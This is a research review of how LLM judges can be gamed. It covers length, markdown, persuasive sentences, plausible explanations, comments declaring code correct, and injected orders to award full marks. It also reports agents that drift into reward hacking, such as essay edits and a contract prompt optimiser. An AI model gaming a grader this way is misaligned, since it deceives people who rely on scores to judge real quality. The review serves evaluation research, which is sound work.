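# Which biases of language-model judges do iterating agents discover and exploit?

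## How does an agent come to optimise against a language-model judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, prompted or trained to grade texts or choose between them. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, to filter training data, and to tell an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools) whether its latest draft is better than the one before. Some of the mistakes judges make are systematic. For example, a longer or more polished answer can get a higher grade than it deserves. So an agent that keeps revising to raise its grade may get a better grade without improving its work, even if its only instruction was to improve.

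*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and described its main forms. In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single answer on a scale. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the judge to write out its reasoning, then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life and requests three examples. One chatbot mostly repeats that the money supply grows, while the other explains what happens to interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4, acting as the judge, picks the second answer.

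Either form can be used with or without a reference solution. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the answers it is grading. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Without a reference solution, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials, against 3 of 20 with one. In one case, the wrong answers misled GPT-4 even though it could solve the problem when asked separately. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a good reference answer also discourages the judge from preferring verbose answers.

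*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) expresses a judge's verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work and C is everything else in the prompt (instructions, rubric, perhaps a reference). The agent writes x, so it can change any feature of x that affects the verdict, whether or not that feature is related to quality.

People put up with this because they often have nothing better. A program can't check a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the tasks in Zheng and colleagues' test set, the way it can check a sum against the right answer. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which open-ended questions don't have. Human raters are slow and expensive. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the same gap for developers who train models on creative writing, some of whom use LLM judges as a substitute reward.

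The judges are also fairly good. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But that figure comes from ordinary answers, which nobody had revised to score well with GPT-4. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a class of mistakes can be too rare to noticeably lower a judge's measured accuracy and still dominate an optimiser's output.

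### One turn of the loop

In a refinement loop, an agent repeatedly produces work, gets a score or a critique, and revises, while the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user mentions an interest in playing table tennis. The first draft of the reply is a bland remark that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The critique is that the reply has no information about table tennis and shows no grasp of what the user needs. The revised reply calls it a fun sport that takes quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before. Suppose a judge scored the first draft 4 out of 10 and the second 8. The next turn would then start from the second draft.

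The second reply really is better, but the agent was following the critique and would have followed a bad one just as readily. Madaan and colleagues tested how much the critique matters by making it generic or removing it. On a task where ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The critique shapes much of the revision, and it passes on the judge's preferences along with its good advice.

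### What carries over from one attempt to the next

In Self-Refine, a single model writes the draft, criticises it and revises it. The prompt for each revision contains the task plus every earlier draft y and every earlier critique f:

y(t+1) = M(task, y(0), f(0), …, y(t), f(t))

M is the model together with its instruction to refine. The loop stops when the feedback contains a stop signal or when it reaches a limit, which Madaan and colleagues set at four rounds. The last draft is the output. The drafts and critiques are lost when the conversation ends.

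The gains were very uneven. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while accuracy on maths problems rose from 92.9 to 93.1. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths cases was that everything looked good, so it had little to revise. Blind human raters took part in scoring the dialogue task, so the large gain there should not be dismissed as a judge's mistake. Still, the loop raised scores most on tasks scored by preference, where a judge's errors are also hardest to catch.

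*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the agent into an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into written advice. If the agent fails a household task in a text-based game, for example, the self-reflection model might write that an early action was a mistake and that the agent should try a different one. The advice goes into memory, the game resets, and the actor starts over with the advice in its prompt. The memory usually holds one to three reflections. The design is still in use, for example in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), whose agent keeps at most three.

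Reflexion can use an LLM judge or another kind of evaluator. For question answering, Shinn and colleagues checked for an exact match with the known answer. For the household game, they tried both an LLM and a hand-written rule, which flagged an attempt if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row or took more than 30 actions. With the rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. The loop ends once the evaluator accepts an attempt, so an LLM evaluator that wrongly passes one stops the work early. A false failure leads to bad advice that shapes the next few attempts.

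A prompt optimiser changes the standing instructions that another system follows on every future input. In an early version, described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a model reads past instructions and their scores, sorted from worst to best, and proposes new ones. On a set of school maths problems, the search produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step."

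*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimiser more information by showing it the system's reasoning, the score and any written feedback, which can include the rubric items that the output failed. The optimiser then rewrites the instructions and tests the new version on a small batch of tasks. A version that beats the one it was based on joins a pool of candidates, and the candidate that performs best on a validation set is selected at the end. One single-line prompt asking for a search query grew into a long guide that warned, among other things, against merely paraphrasing the user's question.

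Yang and colleagues scored instructions by accuracy against known answers, so there was no judge to mislead. If an LLM judge supplies the score instead, the same procedure keeps the instructions that judge scores highly. Wahi notes that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation from one refinement loop may spoil one answer. However, people can read a prompt, compare it with the previous version and roll it back.

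### When the score and the quality part

Two quantities matter from here on. The judge score, S, is the number the agent tries to raise. Independent quality, Q, is what human raters, tests or some other check that the agent does not optimise find in the same work. For a draft t and its revision t+1, in-context reward hacking means:

S(t+1) > S(t) and Q(t+1) ≤ Q(t)

If an essay's judge score rises from 6 to 8 while a panel of teachers still gives it a 6, the case counts as optimising against the judge. If the teachers' score had risen from 6 to 7, the judge would have been too generous, but the case would not count because the essay would have improved.

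This follows Pan, He and colleagues (2024), who observed the pattern in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* when GPT-3.5 edited college application essays. Wahi describes the typical case as one where quality strictly falls, but adds that an exploit can also leave quality unchanged. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Pan, Jones and colleagues, uses the term more broadly, identifying reward hacking by a harmful side effect, as when an agent makes its tweets more controversial and increases both engagement and toxicity. The engagement in that example is real and the harm is the toxicity, so the failure is different from a judge overrating the work.

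One noisy rating can satisfy the inequality by luck, so a careful study needs evidence from more than one step. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model's weights against judges rather than running a refinement loop, but their rule for identifying exploits carries over well. They tracked the share of answers that fit a known cheating pattern and were accepted by the judge but marked wrong by a hidden checker. They counted an exploit only if this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. Measuring from the starting level keeps the judge's original errors out of the count.

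An online judge takes part in the loop and may see its history, while an offline judge is a fresh copy of the same model that sees only the finished text. If the online score rises and the offline score does not change, the conversation history is probably inflating the grade. If both rise, that is weak evidence of better work, because both judges have the same biases.

### Bias, exploit, attack and software fault

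A bias is a consistent error in a judge's scores, and it exists whether or not anyone optimises against it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on prompt-optimisation loops in commercial use, describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to a code library with production passwords written into the source and error handling that silently discarded every error. The judge praised the error handling as defensive. An agent can exploit a bias only if the error varies with something the agent can change. A judge that adds one point to every answer, for example, still ranks the answers correctly, so the top-scoring draft is still the best one.

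An exploit is unprompted when an agent gains from such an error while trying to improve its work. In Wahi's report, a judge compared an agent's explanations of contract problems with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. A prompt optimiser began to open every explanation with a stock preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding contract problems did not change. Nothing in the record of earlier edits had pointed the optimiser towards those terms.

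In a deliberate attack, someone sets out to raise the score without improving the work. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original to test whether judges would prefer the padded version. This counts as an attack even though GPT-4 did the rephrasing, because it was following the researchers' instructions. Planting a prompt injection is also an attack: the person puts text inside the graded work that the judge treats as an instruction, such as an order to award full marks.

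Software faults can produce score gains that look very similar to those from exploiting a judge. In another of Wahi's cases, the optimiser was rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without scores, and the surrounding program filled in a 3 for every missing number without reporting an error. A flat 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program promoted the empty prompt. The gain came from the error-handling code, because the judge had stopped grading. Faulty answer keys do similar harm. A data-loading bug in the same project marked some bad contracts as compliant, and the optimiser responded by deleting correct tax rules from the agent's prompt. A less biased judge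 would not have helped, because the judge was applying the label it had.

To show that an agent found a bias, a study has to establish that the judge score rose, that independently measured quality did not, and that nobody told the agent to target the bias. The contract vocabulary case comes close to meeting all three conditions, but it measures quality by precision, which measures whether the agent found the right problems, while the judge graded how well the agent explained them. The compliance suites in which Wahi used that kind of judge also had fewer than twenty cases each, so the size of the jump is a rough figure.

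The test leaves out intent. An optimiser that tries ten rewrites and keeps the top scorer will keep the one that happens to contain terms the judge favours, then start the next round from it. Wahi argues that this selection can be enough to produce an exploit, even if the optimiser has no representation of the judge's weakness. Written critiques make it a little less clear that the agent "found" the exploit. If the judge criticises an explanation for lacking a standard term and the agent adds it, the agent has only followed the feedback. This still counts as an unprompted exploit, because the person who set the task asked only for better work, but the agent has had to discover much less than one that receives only a score.

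## Which features raise a judge's score without making the work better?

Longer answers often win because they contain more, so counting how often a judge picks them can't show that the judge is biased. Researchers instead take one answer, change a single feature, keep the content the same, and have the judge grade both versions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) expresses what a fair judge should do as an equation:

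E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here x is an answer, s(x) is its score, E is the average, and T is a rewrite that keeps the answer's facts and logic. If T shifts the average score, the judge is biased toward or against whatever T changed. One rewrite inserts a plausible academic citation, and another adds a few scholarly terms.

It is hard to ensure that T leaves the content unchanged. A language model usually does the rewriting, and a model told to lengthen an answer may add a useful example. In the better studies, people therefore also judge whether the new version is an improvement.

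### Twelve biases in six judges

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for twelve types of bias in this way, using a framework called CALM. The judges were ChatGPT, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GLM-4, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-72B, all from 2024 or earlier. For nine of the types, the judge chose between two answers, and the robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the change.

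Judges sometimes change their verdicts when they see the same prompt again, so Ye and colleagues also measured a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same on a rerun. A robustness rate of 0.85 suggests bias if the consistency rate is 0.99, but could be random variation if it is 0.86. The consistency rate was between 0.970 and 0.999 on questions with factual answers (the first three rows below) and between 0.856 and 0.925 on the general preference data (the next six rows).

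| Type in CALM | What changes | Where the change is | Result, from worst to best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | The answer gets longer | Answer | 0.884–0.977 |
| Fallacy oversight | The reasoning contains an error | Answer | 0.917–0.985 |
| Sentiment | The tone becomes emotional | Answer | 0.651–0.804 |
| Position | The two answers swap places | Order of answers | 0.566–0.832 |
| Authority | The answer gains an invented citation | Answer | 0.662–0.865 |
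| Compassion fade | The answer carries a well-known model's name | Label on the answer | 0.835–0.877 |
| Bandwagon | A note claims that most people prefer one answer | Judge's instructions | 0.610–0.791 |
| Distraction | A note adds an irrelevant detail about one answer's author | Judge's instructions | 0.713–0.878 |
| Diversity | A note gives one answer's author a social identity | Judge's instructions | 0.679–0.914 |
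| Chain of thought | The judge reasons step by step first | Judge's instructions | Accuracy rises by 0.8–7.0% |
| Self-enhancement | The judge scores its own answer | Choice of judge | 16.6% below to 9.4% above other judges' scores |
| Refinement awareness | The judge sees how the answer was revised | Judge's prompt | Score changes by −5.5% to +2.2% |

The effect of an invented citation has to be measured against the consistency rate, the share of verdicts a judge keeps on a plain rerun. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when a fake source was added to one answer and 85.6% on a rerun, so the citation had almost no effect. ChatGPT kept 66.2% with the fake source, compared with 90.6% on a rerun.

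Robustness rates also don't show whether a change helps or hurts an answer. Sentiment has some of the lowest rates in the table, but Ye and colleagues found that emotional rewrites mostly hurt an answer's chances, fearful ones the most and cheerful ones the least. An agent facing these judges would do better to sound neutral.

### Length

Length was one of the first biases that researchers tested, for example with the padded lists in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study. By 2024 it was distorting public rankings enough that AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline model's, added a correction. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes how this length-controlled win rate works. A regression first predicts the judge's choices from several factors, one of which is the difference in length. The benchmark then removes the length term and recalculates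 how often the chatbot would win. In simplified form:

P(win) = σ(m + ℓ)

The term m is the chatbot's advantage at equal length, ℓ is the part due to length, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose a chatbot wins 65% of comparisons, and the regression finds m = 0.20 and ℓ = 0.42. Setting ℓ to zero leaves σ(0.20), or a win rate of 55%. The correction made it harder for chatbots to raise their rank by writing longer answers, and it brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous chatbots' answers.

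However, correcting for length may also remove credit that longer answers deserve. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also reports a 2024 analysis that split the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects how much information the answer carries. Longer answers won mainly because they carried more information. A judge's preference for length is therefore partly a preference for content, although the extra information can be irrelevant or wrong.

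The newest measurements disagree about whether judges still favor longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026, on answer pairs from MT-Bench, the set of chatbot conversations that Zheng and colleagues introduced. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict never exceeded 0.011.

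*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found large effects in some of the same models. It used 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12.

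In Norman and colleagues' data, those three pro-length judges have correlations of 0.0025 or less. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measure different things. MT-Bench pairs are ordinary answers by different chatbots, which differ in many ways besides length, and those differences could easily hide a preference for padding. An agent that pads its own draft creates a pair much more like Soumik's. His result is therefore more relevant here, although his sample is small. With 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts.

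Soumik also tested the judges on pairs where the longer answer was better, by cutting off 25 complete answers partway through and pairing each with the original. All five judges, including those that penalize padding, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Reward models, which developers train to output a score directly, also differ in whether they favour long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, using a language model to make solutions two to three times longer while keeping the same answer. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct solution over a wrong one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was long, but only 49.5% when it was short. The other four did better when the correct solution was the short one. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was short and 56.2%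 when it was long. Agents can exploit a preference for brevity too, because a short wrong answer can outscore a longer correct one.

### Headings, lists and other formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges, and a slightly smaller one on Llama 3.3 70B. He presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. The bias scores in favour of markdown were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. He averaged the scores over both orders of the two versions, so a preference for the first answer can't explain them.

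Markdown formatting may make text slightly easier to read, but most judges reward it far more than that would justify. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human figure at 53%. Two annotators and 30 pairs give only a rough estimate of the human preference, and headings would probably help more in a long technical manual than in a short answer.

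An agent can easily change formatting, since turning paragraphs into bullet points takes no new knowledge of the subject. A revision that adds structure often makes the text longer too.

### Confident wording

The most detailed recent evidence on confidence comes from judges that can use tools. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the full record of an agent's work and let them run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's originally correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent.

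In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note's effect shrank steadily as its wording weakened from "definitely" to "likely" to "appears" to "might". The effect was largest when the note cited a domain expert and smallest when it cited another LLM judge. Even a hedged remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work flipped about one in ten correct verdicts.

These figures overstate what an agent could gain from sounding sure of itself. The note was usually in the judge's instructions, which the author of the graded work can't edit. When Brown and colleagues moved it into the record of the agent's work, the effect fell by roughly half. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure also turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than false claims of success did, and an agent trying to raise its grade would only claim success.

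### Flattery, authority and five other kinds of persuasion

Maths is a good place to test persuasion because complimenting the grader doesn't change whether a solution is correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used questions from six maths benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors, and people checked them. Judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. The sentences used seven techniques, based on Aristotle's division of rhetoric into appeals to reason, emotion and character. The table shows detailed results for four of the 14 judges, giving 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each technique.

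| Technique | What the added sentence does | Combinations where the average score rose | Average rise in those combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 of 24 | 3.55% |
| Authority | Cites an expert's approval | 18 | 2.49% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for the author's effort to be rewarded | 23 | 2.34% |
| Identity | Links the solution to the judge's role or values | 20 | 2.33% |
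| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

The last two columns are easy to misread. If a sentence had no effect, random variation would still raise the score in about 12 of the 24 combinations, so the results for majority appeals are what chance would produce, and those for flattery are not much better. The average rises exclude every combination in which the score fell, which makes each technique look stronger than it is.

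Several of these sentences lowered GPT-4o's scores. Majority appeals lowered them on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%, and flattery lowered them on five. GPT-3.5 was much easier to sway. On one benchmark, a consistency appeal raised its average score from 3.88 to 4.19, or 8%. Larger models weren't always more resistant. Among the 14 judges, more of the appeals worked on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than on the 8-billion-parameter version.

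Most of these effects are small in absolute terms. On one benchmark, for example, the consistency appeal raised Qwen 2.5 14B's average score from 3.57 to 3.63. The judges' high scores before any persuasion were a bigger problem, since GPT-3.5 already gave these wrong solutions about 4 out of 5. Combining consistency and identity appeals had more effect, raising Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by 5.8% to 10.6%. When Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions, a consistency appeal also raised one set's win rate from 36% to 42%.

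### Explanations that sound right

Persuasive sentences like these are fairly easy to spot, and few agents would add them during ordinary editing. A well-written explanation of a wrong answer is harder to catch and can distort the score as much.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain justification cut this to 29.7%, and the reasoning that the model had produced along with its answer cut it to 28.6%.

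Cai and colleagues also tried 41 deliberate persuasion techniques, which brought the rate down to 29.9%. On average, these techniques worked no better than ordinary explanations of the answer. The explanations that raters found most rhetorical did not have larger effects either.

The explanations made judges more willing to accept correct answers too. To separate a more lenient judge from a less discerning one, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

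d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

CRR is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, IRR is the share of correct answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A high d′ means the judge tells right answers from wrong ones well. A low c means it accepts answers readily. Plausible explanations lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45 on average and left d′ about the same, so the judges accepted answers more readily but told right ones from wrong ones about as well as before.

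Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which made up for most of the extra wrong ones. Someone who monitored only accuracy would miss the increase in accepted wrong answers. An agent that tends to produce wrong answers with good explanations would benefit from this leniency every time.

The effect seems to depend on what the explanation says. Replacing it with generic filler made judges very slightly stricter, and replacing it with an explanation from a different question made them much stricter. Most judges rejected fewer wrong answers when given an explanation, but two newer judges rejected more. With a plain explanation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Newer judges don't reliably resist explanations, however. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 35.4% to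 27.1%, and explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions.

### Comments and names in code

Code offers a clean test because comments and variable names don't affect what a program does. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected human-written solutions to 200 beginner programming problems in each of five languages, one correct and one incorrect per problem. They removed the original comments, then changed one feature at a time and asked judges whether each program was correct.

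The most effective way to get wrong code accepted was to add a comment declaring the code correct. This lowered GPT-4o's rejection rate for wrong Python programs from 63.1% to 51.0%. GPT-4o also accepted more of the correct programs, 92.2% instead of 84.7%, so its overall accuracy fell by only about two points, much as it did for Cai and colleagues' judges. A comment saying that an expert had written the code lowered GPT-4o's rejection rate for wrong programs less, by 0.8 to 4.3 points across four languages.

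Moon and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with random 24-letter strings, which make a program much harder for people to read. GPT-4o then rejected only 55.4% of the wrong Python programs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejection rate fell from 63.5% to 51.8%. The judges may have taken the strange names as a sign of sophistication, or they may have found the errors harder to follow. Either way, an agent could raise its score by making its code harder to maintain.

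Adding unused functions made Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more wrong Python programs and GPT-4o accept fewer. Comments that misdescribed the task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by 22 to 27 points. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current judges.

### Position and the judge's own writing

The order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality, but it can change a judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues cite studies of earlier judges in which swapping the answers changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts. In their own tests, the bias varied widely between judges. They presented every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate strayed from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Flash and Qwen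 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when they judged the same pairs repeatedly, so consistent verdicts don't rule out a large bias.

Soumik found almost no position bias, including in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the test used two identical answers, and a judge that detects the match can call a tie. Real comparisons are harder, especially when the answers are close in quality. Ye and colleagues found that position bias got worse with three or four answers, and most judges kept fewer than half of their verdicts when the order changed.

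Judges may also favour text they wrote. In CALM's scoring test, GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers 9.4% higher than the other judges did, while ChatGPT rated its own 16.6% lower. A judge's high score for its own work isn't evidence of bias if the work is good, so *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses independent judges. It treats a judge's preference for its own summary of a news article as legitimate if the independent judges share it, and as illegitimate if they prefer the other model's summary.

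Even that comparison can mislead when a judge can't solve the problem itself. It may pick its own wrong answer because it can't detect the mistake, and it might pick another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each judge with stand-in models of similar ability. On competition maths problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on average, although Qwen2.5-72B still showed a preference of 20%, down from 54.1%. On a multiple-choice general-knowledge test, most of the 11 models kept a significant preference for their own answers.

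An agent revising its own draft gains little from a judge's self-preference. If the agent and the judge are the same model, every draft gets roughly the same bonus. The bias matters more when the judge compares the agent's draft with one written by a person or another model.

### Text that gives the judge orders

In all the cases so far, the judge is still grading but gives too much weight to the wrong thing. For example, it takes a comment declaring that a program is correct as evidence. With a prompt injection, the judge instead follows instructions in the text, so the quality of the work can become irrelevant. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat attacks on judges as a security problem with its own category.

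Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how often a judge's score can be changed by the simplest kind of injection, an undisguised order about the score. They tested it on five judges across four grading tasks, with 50 examples per task. An attempt succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

The order worked 66.7% of the time on Gemma 3 4B, 60.1% on Llama 3.2 3B and 57.5% on Gemma 3 27B. It worked less often on the stronger commercial models, at 32.4% for GPT-4 and 29.8% for Claude 3 Opus. As worded, the definition of success would also count a score that fell by two points, so the share of attempts that raised the score could be a little lower. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, so their rates shouldn't be used as estimates for the judges of 2026. More elaborate, optimised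 attacks succeeded more often on most of the judges.

A typical persuasive sentence in Hwang and colleagues' study moved the average score by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while a successful injection moves a score by at least two points. But an agent that is only trying to improve an essay has plenty of reasons to add headings, detail and explanations, and no obvious reason to write an order to the grader.

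### What the author of a text can change

An agent that writes a single text controls its length, format, tone and explanations, and could insert an instruction to the judge. It doesn't control which answer the judge sees first unless it also sets up the comparison. Other errors depend on the design of the grading, which the agent normally doesn't control. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering the rubric, relabeling the scores or changing the reference answer shifts the scores.

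| Feature | Who can change it | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Author | Bias score from −0.12 (favours short) to +0.44 (favours long) | Soumik |
| Headings, lists and bold text | Author | Bias score from +0.10 to +0.76 | Soumik |
| Persuasive tone | Author | Average rises of 0.9–3.6% where scores rose; some judges mark it down | Hwang and colleagues |
| Plausible explanation | Author | Judges reject 12.7–13.8 points fewer wrong answers on average | Cai and colleagues |
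| Comment declaring code correct | Author | GPT-4o rejects 9.4–12.3 points fewer wrong programs | Moon and colleagues |
| Injected instruction | Author | Succeeds in 29.8–66.7% of attempts in its simplest form | Maloyan and Namiot |
| Match between writer and judge | Whoever chooses the models | Own answers score from 16.6% lower to 9.4% higher | Ye and colleagues |
| Position | Whoever sets up the comparison | First answer's win rate is 0.2–19.2 points away from 50% | Norman and colleagues |
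| Expert's opinion in the judge's instructions | Whoever writes the judge's prompt | Overturns up to 40% of correct verdicts | Brown and colleagues |
| Rubric order, score labels and reference answer | Whoever designs the grading | Scores shift by amounts that vary between judges | *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* |

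## Does an agent that only tries to improve its text drift into the judge's errors?

The experiments in the previous section tested how judges react to deliberately added padding, headings or false claims, but an agent told only to improve its work might never add them. Three experiments from 2024 let a model revise its work without asking it to target any weakness. In each one, the measure the model was raising diverged from what a person would want from the work. The causes seem to differ, and only the essay-editing experiment by Pan, He and colleagues used a panel of human raters.

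### Editing college essays

Pan and colleagues started from 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge and another as the author, and neither was told that the other was a language model. The judge scored the essay and wrote feedback, the author revised it, and the new version went back to the judge. Each run had five revisions, giving a trajectory of six essays including the original. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4.

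The author's instructions were to edit the essay based on the feedback and not just copy it. The judge's instructions were to suggest improvements even if the essay was already good, so the author always had a reason to change something. Neither prompt mentioned the judge's weaknesses, so any gain from them would be an unprompted exploit.

The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on four items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth (reflection and development of ideas), details (vivid description) and style (the writer's voice and organisation). It also gave an overall score. The author could see the same rubric.

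Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the conversation they showed the author and the judge. Each received either one or three previous rounds, which gives four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, there were 92 trajectories per model.

Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities provided an independent measure of quality. Three of them graded each essay with the same rubric. No rater saw two essays from the same trajectory, so nobody could reward an essay for being a later version. An offline judge, a fresh copy of the model, also graded the essays, and its scores never reached the author.

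With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar average scores. The online judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last revision. Pan and colleagues graph these averages without giving the numbers, so the gap is hard to state exactly.

Conventions was the only rubric item on which the humans and the online judge both saw steady improvement. On depth, details and style, the human scores either levelled off after the first revision or declined towards the end. GPT-3.5 can fix grammar reliably, and grammar is easy to judge. The depth of a reflection is much more subjective, which leaves more room for the judge to be wrong.

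The gap was smaller with GPT-4. The human scores lagged behind the online judge's scores for the middle revisions but rose later, so the essays did seem to improve. Pan and colleagues define reward hacking as a gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' scores, which would include GPT-4's inflated scores, but only GPT-3.5's essays show a decline. They plot the individual rubric items for both models but discuss them only for GPT-3.5. A comparison of just two models is weak evidence that stronger models are less prone to reward hacking.

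### How one essay changed

Pan and colleagues print one complete GPT-3.5 trajectory. The essay is about a student who starts a choral speaking team, finds that most members have skipped practice, and learns to inspire them instead of forcing them to come. It ends with a joke about the team making the top three. The online judge's scores in the table include one for originality, which is not among the four items in the printed rubric.

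| Version | Main change | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | Rephrases most sentences | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | Adds two sentences about leadership at the end | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | Apparently none | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | Cuts the joke and adds more about leadership | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | Adds another sentence about leadership | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

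The judge complained that the original essay lacked vivid sensory description. The author mostly reworded the existing text. For example, muddy water that had clung to the student's trousers now splashed onto them. The judge then praised the essay's vivid sensory descriptions and raised the score for details from 5 to 8.

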